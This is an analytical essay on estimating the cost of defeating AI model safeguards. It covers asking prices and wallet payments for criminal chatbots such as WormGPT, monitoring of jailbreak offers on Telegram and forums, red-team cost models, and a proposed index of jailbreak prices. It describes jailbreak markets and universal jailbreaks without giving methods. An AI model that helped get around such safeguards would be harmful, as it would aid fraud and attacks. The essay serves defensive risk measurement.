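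### Errors that more listings would not remove

The available figures are asking prices, not records of sales, and they differed for the same product within a single summer. Outpost24 recorded DarkBERT at $110 a month and DarkBARD at $100, while Lin and colleagues recorded $90 and $80. WormGPT's original seller asked €100, someone who was probably its developer asked $90, and the survey recorded €109.

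Advertisements also stay up after products stop working. When Lin and colleagues checked in the months to March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, although only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked. A WormGPT sales site was still open in June 2024, ten months after the seller announced that the project had closed. Automated price collection would have kept recording a price for a product nobody could use.

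The number of visible offers can also fall without any change in a safeguard. From 3 August 2023, the seller of FraudGPT deleted or blanked the advertisements that Outpost24 had been following on forums and Telegram, so a researcher who started a week later would have found fewer prices. The closure of a whole forum has a larger effect, because its old prices disappear and its sellers move to places that researchers may not watch.

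Copies and impostors make the sample of prices look larger than it is. Kaspersky found websites selling fake access to WormGPT, with different designs, payment methods and prices. An analyst who searched for the name and counted each site as another observation of WormGPT's price would instead be recording what swindlers thought people would pay.

Most of the recent figures come from security firms that sell protection against these tools and choose which offers to write about. Outpost24 concludes that the tools showed "remarkable profitability", but its evidence is asking prices and signs of interest, with no sales figures. Flashpoint argues that organisations need direct intelligence from criminal forums, which it sells. The firms' observations may well be accurate, but a new chatbot at $200 a month is more newsworthy than another cheap copy of an old one, so published prices may be higher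 than typical ones.

Collecting a thousand more listings would narrow the confidence interval and leave all of these errors in place.

### WormGPT's wallets

Payments are better evidence than advertisements. Lin and colleagues linked 84 payments to WormGPT, made between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They valued the 27 Bitcoin payments at $26,783 and the 57 Ethereum payments at $1,542, which add up to the published total of $28,325. The average was about $992 per Bitcoin payment and $27 per Ethereum payment, while the service's asking price was €109, or about $120, a month.

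Customers who paid in Bitcoin might have bought more expensive products, since the seller also offered a year's access for €550 and a private installation for €5,000. But everything on the price lists that Outpost24 collected cost more than $27.

A mistake in the conversion to dollars is the more likely explanation. The Bitcoin address received 0.2414 bitcoin, so a total value of $26,783 would mean one bitcoin was worth about $111,000. Two days after the last payment, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported in *Fortune* that bitcoin was trading at $26,500. The Ethereum address received 2.41 ether, so a total value of $1,542 would mean one ether was worth $639. *Fortune* gave ether's price as about $1,600.

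The two dollar amounts are almost exactly the prices of one bitcoin and one ether in mid-October 2023, which the cryptocurrency news site Forkast gave as $26,745 and $1,543. The researchers seem to have reported the exchange rates instead of multiplying by them.

Multiplying gives about $6,470 in bitcoin and $3,720 in ether, or roughly $10,200 altogether. The coins may have been worth more when customers paid, but even at $35,000 a bitcoin and $2,500 an ether, the total would be under $15,000.

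The corrected average is $121 per payment, which is very close to €109. The match may be a coincidence, because the averages for the two addresses are $239 and $65. The $65 average is below every advertised price for a month's subscription, so some customers may have received discounts or paid in instalments, or that address may have had other uses.

The price list gives some idea of what the Bitcoin payments bought. Twenty monthly subscriptions at €100 and seven yearly ones at €550 would come to about $6,440, which fits the total well, though other combinations would too. A private installation, the most expensive product at €5,000 (about $5,500), does not fit, because the other 26 customers would then have paid an average of only $37 each. Probably nobody bought one through this address at full price, so the €5,000 asking price is not evidence that anyone valued WormGPT that highly.

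Other evidence about sales gives quite different totals.

| Evidence | Implied takings |
|---|---|
| 84 payments, converted at October 2023 prices | About $10,200 |
| 84 payments, as published | $28,325 |
| 200 customers paying €100 each | About $22,000 |
| 200 customers paying €500 each | About $110,000 |

The programmer who created WormGPT gave the figure of 200 customers in an interview with Krebs on Security (2023), which put the price of a licence at €500 to €5,000. The wallets neither confirm nor rule out that figure. Sales began on 28 June, three weeks before the first traced payment, and some customers may have paid through other addresses. The programmer may also have exaggerated.

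The addresses that received the money could have belonged to WormGPT's creator, a partner or an impostor. Outpost24 found two people offering WormGPT through separate Telegram channels, one of whom dismissed all other sellers as resellers or scammers. The project closed on 9 August, but payments continued for another five weeks. Lin and colleagues made a payment themselves and received nothing in return.

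The wallets show that people sent money for something called WormGPT. If one seller owned both addresses and had expected this revenue, that seller could rationally have spent at most $10,200 on finding a method, just over a third of what the published total implies.

Even complete accounts would not show the cost of defeating a commercial safeguard, because the original WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model. In a farewell message, its seller called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and pointed out that anyone could use the same free model.

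One day after the closure, a seller on the same forums advertised Evil-GPT for $10 as the best alternative, according to SOCRadar. An index tracking the price of the best-known unrestricted chatbot would have fallen about 90 percent overnight, although no AI company had changed its defences.

### When monitors find no offers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Over the following week, researchers at the security company ZeroFox found someone on Telegram offering jailbreaks for older Claude models, without stating a price, but found no Telegram offers for the two new models (ZeroFox, *Flash Report*).

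One explanation is that the new models were harder to jailbreak. This is consistent with tests in July by Timm and colleagues, who found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But a week gives sellers little time. Also, on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, which would have removed many potential sellers and customers.

A free method may also have been available. On 10 June a member of a Russian-language forum posted a method, with a demonstration, that they claimed got around Fable 5's restrictions on information security topics. ZeroFox does not say whether anyone tested it. If it worked, the price of a jailbreak for those topics was zero throughout the week, and an analyst who counted only Telegram offers would have missed the free method.

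How much an analyst should learn from finding nothing depends on how likely the monitors were to find something. Imagine an analyst who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a cheap method exists, and that monitors would see it 40 percent of the time. In 100 such situations, the method exists in 50, and the monitors miss it in 30 of those. In the other 50 there is nothing to see. The monitors therefore find nothing in 80 cases, and the method exists in 30 of the 80, or 37.5 percent. In general, if P is the initial probability and d is the chance of detection, the probability after an empty search is

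P′ = P(1 − d)/(1 − Pd)

The same empty search would lower the probability from 50 to 9 percent if the detection rate were 90 percent, but only to 47 percent if the rate were 10 percent.

Repeating the search helps less when some methods circulate where monitors can't see them. If each month brought an independent 40 percent chance of detection, three empty months would reduce the probability to 18 percent. Suppose instead that half of all methods circulate only in private groups that monitors can't enter, and that monitors have an 80 percent chance each month of detecting a method in the other half. The first empty month also lowers the probability to 37.5 percent in this case, but three empty months lower it only to 34 percent, and no number of further searches can push it below a third.

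The private share may be growing. Flashpoint thinks criminals are increasingly running AI on their own machines, so they no longer need to talk to developers or buy access on public forums. Flashpoint benefits from calling this a "major visibility gap", but the trend is plausible given how many free uncensored models are available.

Fake offers weaken the inference further. If monitors see an offer 40 percent of the time when a method exists and 30 percent of the time when none does, finding no offer lowers the probability that a method exists from 50 percent to only 46 percent. Finding an offer raises it from 50 to 57 percent.

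Two teams could estimate the detection rate by searching separately and comparing lists, much as biologists estimate the size of an animal population. If the second team finds 15 offers and six of them are also on the first team's list, the first team's estimated detection rate is 40 percent. This is probably an overestimate, because it leaves out offers that neither team can reach.

### From a cost to a number of attackers

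A risk analyst needs to know how many people a given cost would stop, which depends on what they can afford. The table uses 1,000 invented would-be misusers.

| Most they can spend | People | Able to pay $100 | Able to pay $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| More than $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |

Raising the cost from $100 to $1,000 prices out 300 people. Raising it from $1,000 to $10,000 could price out between 0 and 100, and the analyst would need to know more about the richest group to say how many.

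An analyst can combine this estimate with the one for missing offers. If the cost is equally likely to be $100 or $1,000, the expected number able to pay is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 = 250. An empty search reduces the chance of the $100 method to 37.5 percent and the expected number to about 213. An analyst who took the empty search as proof that no cheap method existed would report 100, less than half that number.

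Uncertainty about fraud also affects the estimate of how many people could afford a service. With only ten test orders in the 2023 survey, the effective price of a $90 service could have been anywhere from $97 to $257. If budgets in the middle group are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $100 to $1,000, about 400 people could afford the service at $97 and 277 at $257, a difference of almost a third.

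Somebody with $5,000 in the bank can afford to spend $100 but may not be willing to risk it on a stranger's promise. The 600 people priced out of the commercial model can still try a free uncensored one, so the calculation counts people kept away from one product, not crimes prevented.

Damage from sophisticated actors should be calculated separately. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 ordinary misusers, there are five state-backed teams that would each cause $10 million of damage, compared with $10,000 for each ordinary misuser who can pay. When the cost of defeating the safeguard rises from $100 to $1,000, ordinary damage falls from $4 million to $1 million, but the teams still cause $50 million. The total falls from $54 million to $51 million, less than 6 percent. The total alone does not show that the safeguard prevented three quarters of the ordinary damage and none of the damage from the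 teams.

A scale described by Murray and colleagues could help keep the groups separate. It has five levels of operational capacity, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of highly capable institutions. An analyst could estimate costs from market prices at the lowest levels and from expert hours at the highest.

### How published risk models get this number

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues bases the cost of evasion on red-team hours. Each tester tries to get answers to a fixed set of harmful requests, and the developer grades every answer from 0 to 1 against what the unprotected model would provide. This gives a curve for each tester showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer combines these curves and adds time for bans to estimate how long evasion takes.

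The model measures time, so money hardly affects its results. Its novices can have almost $30,000, while every monthly subscription in the 2023 survey cost less than $200, so it would make little difference whether a working jailbreak cost $50 or $500. The important facts are whether one is for sale at all and when it appeared.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example parameters, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit. The developer allows itself one month to respond after noticing a problem, which leaves two months to notice it. Monitors with an independent 40 percent chance of detecting the problem each month would take 2.5 months on average, so they would often be too late, but the developer in the example also has classifiers, a bounty programme and a permanent red team.

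In their nine models of cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then estimated how each of the four parts of the risk would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two tests of hacking skill. Nine human experts did this for only one scenario. For estimates on a larger scale, the researchers used language models instructed to act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

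The risk estimate has no separate input for circumvention cost. A test of hacking skill measures what a model can do, so adding a filter to the public version may not change the score. The filter would affect the risk estimate only if the experts accounted for it when estimating another input, such as the number of attackers.

An analyst could add the missing step by multiplying the number of attackers by the share who can afford the cost. In the invented example, that share is 40 percent at $100 and 10 percent at $1,000. The result would be only as good as the original count of attackers, one of the quantities the human experts disagreed on most. Using language models would not clearly solve this, since they often gave much lower estimates for such quantities than people did. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

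### A better index

Cambridge's daily index of text-message verification prices works because the product is standard and buyers can check it quickly. A chatbot subscription is neither standard nor quick to check, so an index for AI would have to track the price of results instead of subscriptions.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several messages, gives a suitable formula. The expected cost of a successful jailbreak is

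c = b/a

where b is the average effort spent per task and a is the share of tasks on which the attack succeeds. Effort can be money. If a $90 subscription covers 20 test tasks, each attempt costs $4.50. If sellers deliver 70 percent of orders and the service completes 60 percent of the tasks, the cost per completed task is $4.50/(0.7 × 0.6), or $10.71.

*TRACE* then divides this cost by the cost of the same tasks on an undefended model, so a defence that adds no cost scores 1. If a hosted uncensored model completed the tasks for $1 each, the ratio would be 10.7. Part of that ratio would come from differences in profit margin and model quality between the two products.

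The tasks would have to stay the same from month to month, with harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests where possible. They should also cover several domains. When Timm and colleagues had experts choose the jailbreak combinations, they found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Averaging across all five domains would have hidden the improvement in biology.

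Researchers would have to make many more test purchases than in 2023. If the true delivery rate is 70 percent, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 80 orders, or roughly $7,300 at $90 each. The small number of sellers is a bigger obstacle than money, since the 2023 survey identified only 11. Repeat orders from one seller measure only that seller's reliability. Researchers would do better to buy from every seller at regular intervals and keep a separate record for each.

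The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when Lin and colleagues asked what the product could do, and refused to sell it. Careful testers ask more questions than ordinary customers, so an index might leave out the most cautious sellers.

Monthly purchases would also fund criminals. The people running an index could ask sellers for a free copy before paying, as Lin and colleagues did. They could also publish only averages, after a delay, to avoid advertising the sellers who deliver.

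The most important design choice would be to keep separate series for account controls and model safeguards.

| Series | Monthly measurement | What mainly moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain resold access | Cost per day of working access to a named model | Account controls |
| Jailbroken access | Cost per completed task on the same model | Account controls and model safeguards |
| Hosted uncensored model | Cost per completed task | Computing costs and demand |
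| Paid search | Testers' cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Discovery cost |

To compare the first three series, the index would convert them to the cost of a typical month's use. Suppose jailbroken access rises from $40 to $70 a month, plain access rises from $10 to $15, and the uncensored model stays at $20. The premium for jailbroken access over plain access then grows from $30 to $55. Account controls probably explain $5 of the $30 increase in the price of jailbroken access, and model safeguards could explain up to $25. The steady price of the uncensored model makes a general rise in demand or computing costs a less likely explanation, though sellers of jailbreaks may still have increased their profits.

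The paid search is the only series that would be informative when nothing is for sale, because testers who fail to find a jailbreak know how many times they tried, while monitors who find no offers can only estimate what they missed. If 1,000 independent random attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Dividing the cost of an attempt by 0.3 percent then gives a minimum expected cost of finding a jailbreak this way.

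Random searching is also cheap enough to repeat every month. Timm and colleagues compared it with expert-guided attacks across two models and five domains, and the two methods ranked the ten model-domain combinations very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93. An automated search could therefore track changes between occasional expert tests. It would miss newly invented attacks, and their version also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

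Testers could use a gap between the cost of the paid search and the market price to decide what to investigate. If the search became ten times as expensive while jailbroken access stayed at $40, the sellers might be using an older method that still worked, spreading a higher cost over many customers, or selling a cheaper model under the advertised name. Testers could check for a cheaper model within a day by making test purchases.
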